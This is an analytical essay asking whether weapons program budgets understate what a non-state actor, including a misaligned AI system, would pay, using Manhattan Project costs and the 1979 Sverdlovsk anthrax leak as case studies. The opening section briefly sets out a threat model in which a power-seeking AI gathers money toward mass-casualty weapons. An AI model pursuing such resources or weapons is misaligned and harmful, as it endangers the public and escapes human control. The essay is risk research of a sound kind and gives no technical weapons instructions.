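# State-provided security, territory and legal cover missing from weapons budgets

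## What a weapons budget leaves out, and the argument built on it

The usual measure of what a government spent developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is the program budget, the money that the organisation running the program recorded as spent. Some researchers who study terrorism and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use past budgets as a benchmark. They reason that if a government needed a certain sum to acquire a weapon capable of mass casualties, a non-state actor would need a sum of the same order. A non-state actor is a group, company, person or AI system that acts without a government's authority.

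The benchmarks vary widely in size. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, puts the entry barrier to nuclear weapons at "billions of dollars", along with advanced technology and years of development. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) sorts people who might misuse an AI model into tiers, based partly on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fall below $50,000, and the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The top tier, above $10 million, is meant for states and near-states, but the only weapons program it is based on is the private chemical program of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, at about $69 million. Zhang calls this tier preliminary because data at the upper end are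 thin. Zhang also cites the AI developer Anthropic, which in February 2026 could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could assist "moderately-resourced state programs". Like a budget benchmark, that phrase describes state programs by the amount of resources they have.

People are interested in weapons budgets partly because they fear a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* claims that an attack by AI systems could defeat all human forces combined. An attack would presumably take money, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) holds that how much a misaligned system could gain depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. Comparing the money it could gain with a state's program budget gives a rough test of whether a weapon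 is within its reach. The system is further from the weapon than this comparison suggests if program budgets understate the cost to an actor without a state, and closer if they overstate it.

One objection holds that the budgets understate the cost. Its premises and conclusion are these:

1. A program budget records only what the program itself paid for.
2. The state also gave the program four protections: guarded sites, secrecy laws, immunity from inspection, and freedom to import.
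3. An actor without a state must replace these protections or run the risk of working without them.
4. The program budget therefore understates what such an actor would have to pay.

### The four protections

- A guarded site is land the program controls, with armed guards who may lawfully keep others out. Soldiers at an army test range can turn back a journalist, and the local police will take the soldiers' side.
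- A secrecy law punishes disclosure and lets officials withhold information from courts, press and legislators. A ministry can decline to answer a parliamentary question about a laboratory and prosecute an employee who answers it instead.
- Immunity from inspection is freedom from search, prosecution or outside inspection without the owner's consent. A government that has accepted no inspection agreement can refuse to admit foreign inspectors.
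- Freedom to import is the ability to buy materials and equipment abroad, openly or under licence. A state institute can order from a foreign manufacturer in its own name.

Security, territory and legal cover each depend on other people's compliance. A wealthy private group can buy a ranch, fence it and hire guards, but the guards have to open the gate when the police arrive with a warrant. Unlike the fence and the wages, the right to keep the police out has no market price, and it is what a weapons program needs most.

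### How a protection stays out of the budget

A protection can be missing from a weapons budget because another agency pays for it. Schwartz (1998) met this problem when he directed the most thorough attempt to cost a nuclear arsenal, a four-year study at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, he reported that the United States government had never tried to track all its spending on nuclear weapons. From the 1950s the armed forces mixed nuclear weapons into conventional units, so part of the cost of those units belonged to the arsenal. For the years 1946 to 1996, Schwartz charged 15 percent of that cost, or $1.2 trillion, to the arsenal. A share of 20 percent would have added another $400 billion, and he suspected that the true share in the 1950s and 1960s approached half. He called this the biggest single unknown in the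 study. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when regular troops patrol a laboratory's perimeter. The army's budget covers their pay, and how much of it to charge to the laboratory is a matter of judgement.

Governments can also obtain things by compulsion, requisitioning land and conscripting guards at prices they set themselves or without payment. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly recounts in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that rulers in early modern Europe often expected their soldiers to live by commandeering and looting from civilians. The royal accounts would show only part of what such a war took from the population. Where the state compensates an owner, the payment enters some budget, and the hidden cost shrinks to the gap between that payment and what a willing seller would have asked.

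Other protections are legal powers, which programs aren't charged for. Guarding secrets does involve some ordinary spending, such as the wages of investigators who clear employees. Brookings' *Atomic Audit*, the book that came out of Schwartz's study, has a chapter on the costs of nuclear secrecy, with a box on the typical cost of security investigations. But the program pays nothing for the threat of prison that keeps cleared employees quiet, and a program without that threat would have to find another way to secure their silence.

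A budget that ends when the weapon works also leaves out cleanup, which can take decades. Schwartz expected the cleanup of American nuclear weapons sites to cost as much as several hundred billion dollars, probably close to the cost of producing the weapons, and to run to 2070 and beyond. He attributed the size of the bill to the government putting production first and spending little on cleanup, and he warned that strict secrecy makes it easier for officials to cut corners. Freedom from outside scrutiny therefore made the program look cheaper while it ran.

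Finally, some protections come from other states. A government can keep inspectors away only as long as foreign governments respect its refusal, and it can import openly only as long as foreign officials grant the licences. A definition that Tilly borrows from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe applies here: an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back up its decisions. No treasury pays directly for that backing, and other governments can withdraw it, so even a state's immunity from inspection and access to imports are less secure than its fences and statutes.

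### Imputed cost and replacement cost

Two kinds of estimate could fill the gaps. Imputed cost is the estimated value of something a program used but did not pay for from its own budget. Replacement cost is what an actor without a state would have to pay to get the same protection, if anyone can sell it.

For a guarded site, the imputed cost might be the market rent of the land plus the soldiers' wages. The replacement cost starts from a similar figure, since a private group can buy land and hire guards, but it rises steeply because the group must keep out officials as well as burglars. The two figures differ far more for a secrecy law. The imputed cost is close to nothing, since passing a statute takes a legislature only some hours of debate. The replacement cost may be unlimited, because no private group can buy the lawful power to imprison people who talk, and the group has to rely on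 something weaker, such as loyalty, pay or fear.

The two figures also measure different things. Adding imputed costs to a budget shows what a weapon cost the society that built it, but the argument about non-state actors depends on replacement costs, meaning what an outsider would pay to replace what the state provided. Research on the hidden costs of state arsenals mostly estimates the cost to society, so a large hidden cost to American taxpayers is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay. For example, an actor that did not plan to clean up, or did not expect to exist in 2070, would not count the cost of cleanup.

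Private protection seems to be expensive where it is for sale. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, argues that mafias and gangs emerge where state enforcement is absent and provide primitive state functions, at economic costs "typically much higher" than those of modern governance. These costs fall on the economy as a whole, so they suggest, but don't establish, that the individual buyer pays a high price.

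The economic historian Frederic Lane's concept of protection rent describes the advantage that state programs enjoy. In work that includes Lane (1958), *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, he treated governments as enterprises that produce protection and taxpayers as their customers, often unwilling ones. In Tilly's illustration of the model, a prince spends 50 million pounds on enough force to hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line, and collects 75 million in taxes. The difference of 25 million is his monopoly profit, which Lane called tribute. One of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds of that tax and gets safe access to world markets, while a foreign competitor pays his own prince 15 pounds for the same access. The 5-pound difference is the first merchant's protection rent, the gain to an enterprise that pays less for protection than its rivals do. The publisher's description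 of Lane's collected essays, *Profits from Power*, uses the term more loosely to mean the cost of protecting economic activity from violence, but the narrower sense is the useful one for comparing weapons programs.

Like the favoured merchant, a state weapons program pays little or nothing for its four protections, while a private rival pays their replacement cost or does without. The difference is the state program's protection rent, and a benchmark based on its budget leaves this rent out.

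The analogy is imperfect because both of Lane's merchants can buy protection from a prince, while a stateless actor may find no one to sell it. Lane's notes to the 1958 article support two views of how serious this difference is. He observed that by the seventeenth century a government could hardly hold even one province against outsiders unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom. If protection against states comes only in such large units, an actor who wants to hold a single building against one would have to pay something like the price of an army. But Lane also thought that protection could vary in amount, by time, space, degree of risk and the range of activities covered, so an actor that needs cover briefly, or for only some of its work, might manage with much less than a state provides.

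### Who has made the argument

No published work appears to combine the four steps. The nearest precedent is Schwartz's estimate that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on its arsenal from 1940 to 1996. His total covers spending that no single program budget contained, and he described it as "a floor rather than a ceiling". But he was adding up money spent, by whichever agency, and his findings put no value on the legal powers behind it. He also did not ask what an imitator without a state would pay.

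Other writers cover parts of this argument. Lane and Tilly explain why protection has a cost even when no price is visible, and Skaperdas explains why substitutes for the state are expensive. The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* says that only a few states have nuclear and biological weapons because of large technical, financial and logistical barriers, combined with nonproliferation efforts. It comes close to saying that outsiders face obstacles a budget does not show, though its main concern is that AI could lower the cost. Zhang's scheme describes an attacker by six attributes, including money and infrastructure, but has no separate attribute for territory or legal cover.

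### The case that budgets overstate the cost

States do not spend thriftily on nuclear weapons, and Schwartz's own findings are the best evidence. The explosives themselves were relatively inexpensive for a program of that size. Some 86 percent of the money went on delivering and controlling the weapons and defending against an enemy's. In 1957 the chief of naval operations thought the equivalent of 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, when the United States had already deployed almost six times as many. In 1953 alone, expanding the production of nuclear materials cost almost as much as the entire Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, and by 1964 the surplus of enriched uranium was so large that production for weapons stopped. Schwartz concluded that at least hundreds of billions of dollars went to programs that added little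 or nothing to deterrence. An actor that wanted one weapon, and had no rival service to outspend or arsenal to maintain, would have no reason to buy most of this.

Describing the spending as "waste" requires some care. Jack Mendelsohn's review *Nuclear Reckoning* (1999), in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that countering the Soviet Union with conventional forces alone would have cost considerably more. That argument defends the arsenal as a bargain for a superpower, but it does not make the total cost a sensible benchmark for anyone else.

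The overstatement claim exposes a gap in the argument as usually put. Suppose T is what the actor would spend on the technical work, which may be far less than the state's budget B. For each of the four protections, let R be its replacement cost and L the expected loss from going without it. An actor choosing the cheaper course each time faces a total of

T + min(R₁, L₁) + min(R₂, L₂) + min(R₃, L₃) + min(R₄, L₄).

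The sum is rough, since a single raid can end a program that lacks all four protections, and some state budgets already include guards. But it shows that the budget understates the actor's cost only if the cost added by the protections exceeds the state's excess spending, B minus T. That comparison has to be made in money or risk, and its full test belongs with the evidence on replacement costs.

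Some cost estimates are far below any state weapons budget. Deccan Herald's *Artificial intelligence may save us or may construct viruses to kill us* reports that Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a security research organisation, believes AI may now make it possible to develop a virus capable of killing millions for less than $100,000. That sum leaves almost no room for land, guards or legal cover, so if the work needed any of them, leaving them out would distort the estimate proportionally far more than it would for a program costing billions. Whether the work needs them depends largely on how visible it is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* says that chemical and biological weapons require observable facilities that leave physical traces, and that nuclear weapons require large enrichment plants and detectable materials. If that is right, even a cheap program needs some way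 to hide its work. A program small enough to escape notice would lose much less by having no state support.

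## The Manhattan Project: land, silver, guards and censorship

The Manhattan Project was too big to escape notice. Around 130,000 people worked on it, several thousand residents lost their homes to it, and Tennessee newspapers argued over what it paid for land. But the American public did not learn its purpose until August 1945. The project's accounts survive in enough detail to compare its budget with what other parts of the government contributed.

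### Where the money went

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1,889,604,000, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

| Site or purpose | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium plants) | $1,188,352,000 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plant) | $390,124,000 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103,369,000 | 5% |
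| Los Alamos, New Mexico (design laboratory) | $74,055,000 | 4% |
| Research and development | $69,681,000 | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37,255,000 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $26,768,000 | 1% |

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concluded that building the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. About 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced the nuclear material. In a second breakdown, 73 percent of the spending is listed as "plant", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and the rest as daily operations. Factories of that size stay in one place for years, and they were the main reason the project needed so much land and so many guards.

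The account has no separate line for land, guards or secrecy. Some of that spending is presumably included in the site totals or the $37 million of overhead. The rest is recorded in other agencies' books or not at all.

### Land

At Oak Ridge the government acquired land almost entirely by condemnation, in which the state forces owners to sell and a court settles any dispute over the price. According to an internal history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army engineering command that ran the project, government lawyers filed a petition for 56,200 acres on 6 October 1942, and a federal judge granted possession from the following day. The first owners had to leave by 15 November, less than six weeks later, and others followed in stages until mid-February.

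The government bought 55,180 acres outright for $2,585,470, an average of $46.86 an acre. Its appraisers had first valued the land at $38.70 an acre. The owners of 506 tracts settled at or below the appraised price, and the owners of another 151 held out for about a third more. Juries set the price of the remaining 149 tracts and awarded 41 percent more than the first appraisals.

Those awards give a rough idea of how far the government underpaid, though owners with strong cases were probably the most likely to go to court. In August 1943 some landowners told a House subcommittee that the appraisals were only half the true value. The District rejected the charge, and an investigator from the Department of Agriculture thought the appraisals generous enough. If the landowners were right, doubling the first appraisals would have raised the bill to about $4.3 million. The extra $1.7 million would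 have been less than a tenth of one percent of the project's budget.

The government's payments did not cover all of the owners' losses. Under Supreme Court rulings, the government owed owners the market value of their land but not the cost of moving, and its appraisers ignored the goodwill of local businesses. Some families had recently arrived after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal dam-building agency, took their previous farms. Asking prices for farms rose sharply for miles around as the displaced families all looked for new land at once.

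Other public bodies supplied land free or almost free. The Tennessee Valley Authority let the project use about 1,320 acres free, worth about $62,000 at the average price. The District recorded a cost of one dollar for Roane County's roads and none for Anderson County's. The District could not say what the purchasing operation had cost, because the expenses were part of a general account for military projects. If the fifty-four people who opened the land office each earned $3,000 a year, their wages to June 1944 came to less than $300,000.

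Hanford was almost eight times as large, and the land was much poorer. In its history of the site, the Manhattan District counted 428,204 acres under its control and put the cost at about $5.1 million to the end of 1946, excluding rents and administration. It bought only the core of the site, about 127,000 acres. It leased another 189,000 acres, mostly rough grazing, for about $20,000 a year, and 71,000 acres already belonged to the federal government. The owners of a further 41,000 acres signed wartime agreements restricting how they used their land, including a ban on any use that might increase the area's population. The District paid them a dollar a tract, or $223 in all.

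The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Civilian Displacement* (2017) gives a larger area, 580,000 acres (more than 900 square miles), but the Army's own appraisal covered about 670 square miles. The museum reports that residents had between 28 and 90 days to leave, but some had less. On 5 July 1943, with crop thefts rising and former and remaining owners working side by side, the Army gave everyone still on the core land two days to leave. It then brought in federal prisoners to harvest the fruit. The Wanapum people, who lived there all year, had to resettle at Priest Rapids. Neither they nor the three other Native American peoples who used the land received any payment, so the accounts include no value for what they lost.

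Jury trials over payment for the land began in October 1943, and some awards exceeded the highest valuation offered by the owners' own witnesses. At the end of 1946, 237 cases were still open. *Hanford Site Acquisition (1943)*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), recounts that President Roosevelt asked his cabinet in June 1943 whether the plant could move elsewhere. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, told the Secretary of War that nowhere else in the country would do as well, and the matter ended there.

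A rumour that the Army was taking farms for DuPont, the chemical company building the plant, fed much of the hostility at Hanford. Residents regarded this as an abuse of the government's power. DuPont was only a contractor, and the land was for the government, which, unlike a private company, could lawfully force owners to sell. A private company could only have offered more money. The Hanford site contained more than 3,000 tracts and about 2,000 owners, and in an ordinary sale the last few owners could have asked for almost any price.

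The recorded price of the land at the two sites was $7.7 million, about 0.4 percent of the project's budget. If the government paid half of what the land was worth at both sites, the budget omits an equal amount.

### Silver

Copper was scarce during the war, so one of the Oak Ridge plants used silver for its electrical conductors. The Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons. The project paid for working and shipping the silver but not for the silver itself. Almost all of it went back to the Treasury, the last of it in 1970.

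Published values for this silver run from about $300 million to $600 million. The quantity isn't in dispute. It was roughly 429 million troy ounces, counting in American tons of 2,000 pounds, but an ounce of silver had several prices:

- The Treasury's official monetary value, at which silver backed the currency, was $1.29 an ounce. That makes the loan worth about $554 million.
- The price the Treasury paid American mines for newly produced silver was about 71 cents, which gives $305 million.
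- The wartime market price for foreign silver was about 45 cents, which gives $193 million.

Figures near $600 million probably round up the first of these or treat the tons as metric.

The Treasury got the silver back, so the loan cost the public the use of the money in the meantime, not the value of the silver itself. The government was paying about 2.5 percent a year on its long-term bonds, so if it could have sold the silver for $300 million and borrowed that much less, it would have saved $7.5 million a year. Over three years the imputed cost is $22.5 million, or 1.2 percent of the project's budget. Using the silver's monetary value instead, it is about $42 million, or 2.2 percent.

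A private borrower could not have got these terms. The loan was larger than a year's output from all the world's silver mines, so a buyer in a hurry would have driven up the price, and a lender would have wanted to know what the metal was for. But the project needed silver only because copper was short during the war. A peacetime builder would buy copper instead, so replacing the Treasury's loan would cost close to nothing.

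### Guards and investigators

At their peak, the guards at Oak Ridge alone numbered around 5,000 civilians and several hundred military police. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the District's security division administered both forces. The project therefore probably paid the civilians from its own funds, while the soldiers drew Army pay.

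The investigators were also a mix of military and civilian staff. The District took 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the War Department's counterintelligence pool and recruited many civilians. They worked from eleven branch offices between New York and Pasadena, sometimes posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers, and had access to FBI information. Until the end of 1943, a separate group worked from the Pentagon under the cover of an Army intelligence branch. Its head answered to Groves in practice, but the group belonged to the intelligence staff.

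The Army also assigned drafted scientists and technicians to the laboratories and plants at a soldier's pay. If 5,000 soldiers in all roles served the project for three years, and each cost the Army $3,000 a year in pay, food and housing, the total would be $45 million, or 2.4 percent of the project's budget. Both the number of soldiers and the annual cost are guesses, meant to be generous.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, drawing on a declassified volume of the District's history, reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. Most of the leaks that the District's agents uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance, and only about a hundred were espionage. The agents missed the worst leaks, which came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant there. Both men passed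 information to the Soviet Union, and American investigators learned about the spying at Los Alamos only after the war.

Secrecy may also have delayed the bomb. The District divided its staff into small teams and told each person only what the job required. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this had caused a delay of eighteen months, because people who each knew part of an answer never met. Szilard was a fierce critic of the policy and his estimate cannot be tested, but other scientists who accepted some restrictions also worried about delays. The accounts do not include a value for lost time. If Szilard was even partly right, that time may have been worth more to a government at war than the land and the silver together.

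### Adding up the cash

The project's budget also left out the bombers, a cost unrelated to protection. The Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29s to carry the new weapons. According to a reply beneath Wellerstein's article, that work, including training and supply, cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, or less than $10 million at the time. Another reply gives the price of each aircraft as about $640,000. By these figures, the aircraft and the work together cost about $38 million at the time.

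| Omitted or underpriced item | Basis of the estimate | Imputed cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpayment for land | True value twice the price paid | $7.7 million | 0.4% |
| Free federal land and land-office wages | Local land prices; 54 staff for 20 months | $0.4 million | under 0.1% |
| Treasury silver | 2.5% a year on $300 million for three years | $22.5 million | 1.2% |
| Soldiers as guards, investigators and staff | 5,000 people for three years | $45 million | 2.4% |
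| Bombers | 46 aircraft and their modification | $38 million | 2.0% |
| Total | | about $114 million | 6% |

Most of these assumptions raise the estimate, yet the total is still less than the project spent on raw materials and research. Someone using the Manhattan Project as a benchmark could add the whole amount without changing any conclusion.

The Department of Energy, which now owns Hanford, estimated in 2025 that the remaining cleanup there would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. Wellerstein's table lists the wartime cost of building and running the site as $6.2 billion in 2012 dollars, so even the low estimate is dozens of times larger after allowing for inflation. Hanford went on making plutonium until the 1980s, and most of the waste dates from the decades after the war. Only a small fraction of the cleanup cost can therefore be fairly assigned to the Manhattan Project,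 though no accounting rule sets the exact share.

The agencies that produced Hanford's waste also regulated it for some forty years, which helped the government put off paying for the cleanup. The State of Washington and the federal Environmental Protection Agency had no formal say in the cleanup until they signed an agreement in 1989. A private factory leaking into the Columbia River would have had much more trouble keeping officials away for that long.

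### Powers without a price

Other contributions have no plausible cash value, most strikingly the state's powers over people suspected of leaking. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to pass on defence information, and in wartime a person who gave it to an enemy could face execution. When investigators identified employees of a Berkeley laboratory who were passing information to Soviet officials, the laboratory dismissed them and the Army, where possible, drafted them into posts where it could watch them. A private employer would have lost control of them once it fired them. One man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory was a reserve officer who had taken secret papers with him to a posting in northern Canada. Security officers had the papers confiscated and arranged his transfer to the Pacific.

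The same powers let the project hire people it didn't fully trust. Groves appointed J. Robert Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos despite his past links with Communist groups, and confirmed the decision after an Army investigator reported that he might still be connected with the party. The investigator had suggested giving Oppenheimer bodyguards who would also watch him, and trained agents did accompany him almost continuously. A group without legal authority could also assign someone to watch its chief scientist, but it could not threaten him with the Espionage Act if he talked.

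Censorship worked largely by consent. In 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission. The wartime Office of Censorship relied on a voluntary code, and in June 1943 it asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic research. The request covered the project's purpose but not its existence. Three local newspapers printed the sums the government had deposited for each owner's land at Oak Ridge and kept criticising the prices. Officials answered none of the rumours. The Manhattan District later conceded that a short, harmless statement at the start might have prevented some of the trouble.

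In September 1942 Groves obtained authority to use AAA, the highest priority rating, for the project's orders. Suppliers had to fill AAA orders ahead of those from other customers. The project's accounts record what the steel cost but not the value of getting it first. This power mattered mainly because the same government was rationing steel, which any buyer with money can order in a peacetime market.

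Secret patents mattered even less to anyone but the state. Wellerstein writes in a comment on his own article that by January 1947 the project's patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved some 2,100 patent applications, of which they had filed 1,250, equal to 1.5 percent of all patent applications in 1946. The government wanted a legal claim to the inventions without publishing them. A group that never expects to license its work or defend it in court doesn't need such patents and can leave them off the list.

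The War Department also kept the spending secret from most of Congress. The first money for the Oak Ridge land came from the general appropriation for Army engineers, and the site's original name in the paperwork was the Kingston Army Camp for Demolition Range. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee examined waste in war contracts, asked about Hanford in 1943 and dropped the matter when the Secretary of War asked him to. The House subcommittee that heard the Tennessee landowners that summer made ten recommendations, all about appraisals, payments and the treatment of owners. A few congressional leaders learned what the money was for in 1944.

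### How far the second premise holds

The second premise was that the state supplied the four protections outside the program budget. For the Manhattan Project, this premise needs some qualification for each protection.

The Manhattan Project paid for most of its land and probably for most of its guards. The state's free contribution was a judge's order for 56,200 acres, which took effect within a day, and the right to keep people out afterwards. Adding the full price of land and guards to the project's budget would therefore count part of that spending twice.

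Secrecy laws fit the premise best. They cost the project nothing, and the agents who enforced them were cheap next to the factories.

The project was only partly immune from inspection. Judges, juries and congressmen all looked into the land purchases, but they could not ask what the land was for. No foreign inspectors tried to visit, because no treaty yet gave anyone the right to. The project never had to defend its immunity against another government, so its history is little guide to what such a defence would cost.

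Freedom to import is the weakest of the four here, since the largest cost was in the budget. The $103 million spent on raw materials went mostly to uranium, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and one of the heavy water plants was in British Columbia. The state added the cooperation of allied governments, which a private buyer would not have had.

The leak investigations show most clearly why the law mattered more than the money. When the system worked, each of those 1,500 disclosures ended up with officials who wanted the project to succeed. Even the Soviet spies were reporting to a government that wanted to copy the bomb and could not stop the project. So no leak could have led to a raid. A group hiding from its own government would run that risk with every disclosure, and would have no FBI to help trace the source.

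The number of leaks would depend heavily on the size of the group. The 1,500 cases amount to one for every 87 of the roughly 130,000 people at work, or one for every 400 of the 600,000 temporary and permanent workers that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts over the whole war. At the same rate, a group of a hundred people could expect about one disclosure at most over the same length of time. But wartime patriotism and the threat of prison helped the Manhattan Project keep its rate that low, and the count leaves out leaks that nobody noticed.

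## The Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk: surviving a fatal accident

Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Soviet biological weapons program had to avoid being held to account by other governments. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons seven years earlier, the program continued until 1992.

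### The outbreak and the official story

The site, Compound 19, was a former infantry school that the Ministry of Defence had converted after the war. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), its main function was to mass-produce disease agents for weapons.

The first known victim fell ill on 4 April, and doctors confirmed anthrax a week later. By then a regional commission that included the Soviet deputy health minister had taken charge. Ambulances brought most suspected cases to one hospital, and the dead were buried in one section of a city cemetery. Fire brigades washed buildings, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. The armed forces took little or no part in this work, so other public budgets presumably paid for it.

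Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, and people can catch it by handling or eating infected meat. Posters in Sverdlovsk blamed uninspected meat, and officials burned any they found at checkpoints on roads from the south. Soviet journals repeated this explanation in 1980. In 1988 Soviet physicians told American audiences that there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths, all from intestinal anthrax. The story was hard to dismiss because the disease had been present in the region since before 1917, and livestock south of the city had died of it that April.

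Local medical officials later said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

### Thirteen years of doubt

News of an accident reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. The analysts concluded that the site had released anthrax, but the Soviet government called the charge a lie and refused to let investigators into Sverdlovsk, which it had closed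 to foreigners as a restricted military area.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was not convinced. An American professor living in the city on a fellowship, despite the restrictions, had noticed nothing unusual that April. In 1988 Meselson called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he defended it before a Senate committee.

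The official story lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President Bush in February 1992 that a military accident had caused the outbreak, and he said so publicly in May. In April he had signed a law promising better pensions to the victims' families, but Wampler and Blanton reported nine years later that the survivors had apparently never received the increase.

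### The 1994 study

In June 1992 and August 1993 Meselson took a team to the city to do the investigation he had been requesting since before 1986. The official records were gone, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from other sources in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They removed three names after a new examination of tissue samples and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

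The team then mapped where people had been during the day in the week of 2 April. They had both a home and a work address for 66 patients, coincidentally the same number as the death toll. Sixty of these patients had worked, lived or attended army classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. The team dated the leak from the attendance of five reservists from other districts, whose first class at a neighbouring army base was on Monday 2 April. According to airport weather data, that Monday was the only day between the first class and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip. Six villages where livestock died lay on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

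The map, the dates and the wind all indicated that the anthrax came from the military site, and Meselson gave up the meat explanation. The death toll is less certain. Some witnesses put it at about 105, and one article reported a thousand, but the team's comparison of sources suggested that the compensation list was nearly complete.

The study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing. It estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research the treaty allowed, such as vaccine testing. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped. Even with the source identified, outsiders could argue about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

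### What kept the program going

The Soviet state shut the production plant at Sverdlovsk and moved the work to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. It had made a similar move in 1937, after a scientist at the army's biological institute near Moscow unknowingly carried plague into the capital. He and two other people died, and the Kremlin sent the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. A guarded site protected the program until its location became unacceptable, and after that the state could move the program elsewhere in the territory it controlled.

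State control of hospitals and newspapers delayed exposure of the leak. Meselson and colleagues found that civilian doctors treated the patients and did the autopsies, largely contradicting American intelligence reports from 1980, which claimed that the military had run the emergency and barred civilian doctors from treating victims. After the autopsies, the KGB took the paperwork, and the press did not openly question the meat story until 1990. But the autopsy notes survived, and pathologists published their evidence in 1993.

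Civilian cover hid most of the rest of the Soviet bioweapons program. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Its spending is unknown because, as Zilinskas noted in 2016, the Soviet documents remain classified. Many of the civilian sites belonged to Biopreparat, which the state set up in the 1970s and presented as a pharmaceutical enterprise. A drug or vaccine plant has ordinary reasons to employ microbiologists, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect one.

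That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. According to a summary by NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, members must consult one another if they suspect cheating and cooperate with any investigation that the United Nations Security Council starts. The Soviet Union could veto any such investigation. The treaty has no inspectorate, and UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes verification as elusive and still missing from the regime.

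Governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and expect that any effective version would need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, compares the present treaty to a "gentleman's agreement". It saw an opportunity in President Trump's proposal for an AI system to verify compliance, but the treaty gives nobody a right of entry, which would also limit the data such a system could collect.

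### Visits by consent

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. His account led the British and American ambassadors to deliver a formal protest in Moscow in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers showing how officials prepared their denials. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, British and American experts visited parts of the complex in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

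Yeltsin's government was more forthcoming. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States reached the Trilateral Agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia promised unlimited access at any time to non-military biological sites. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups on reciprocal inspections, on condition that visitors respected confidential information.

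British ministers later gave Parliament slightly different accounts of the visits. Hansard (1994), the official record of debates, records visits to five non-military sites since the agreement, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994. An answer in Hansard (1999) lists four sites, visited in October 1993 and January 1994, and omits the 1992 visit, which may explain the lower number. Russian officials went to three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994. A joint working group met in April and September 1994 to discuss, among other things, a "rules of the road" document for military visits. The group had not met again by April 1999.

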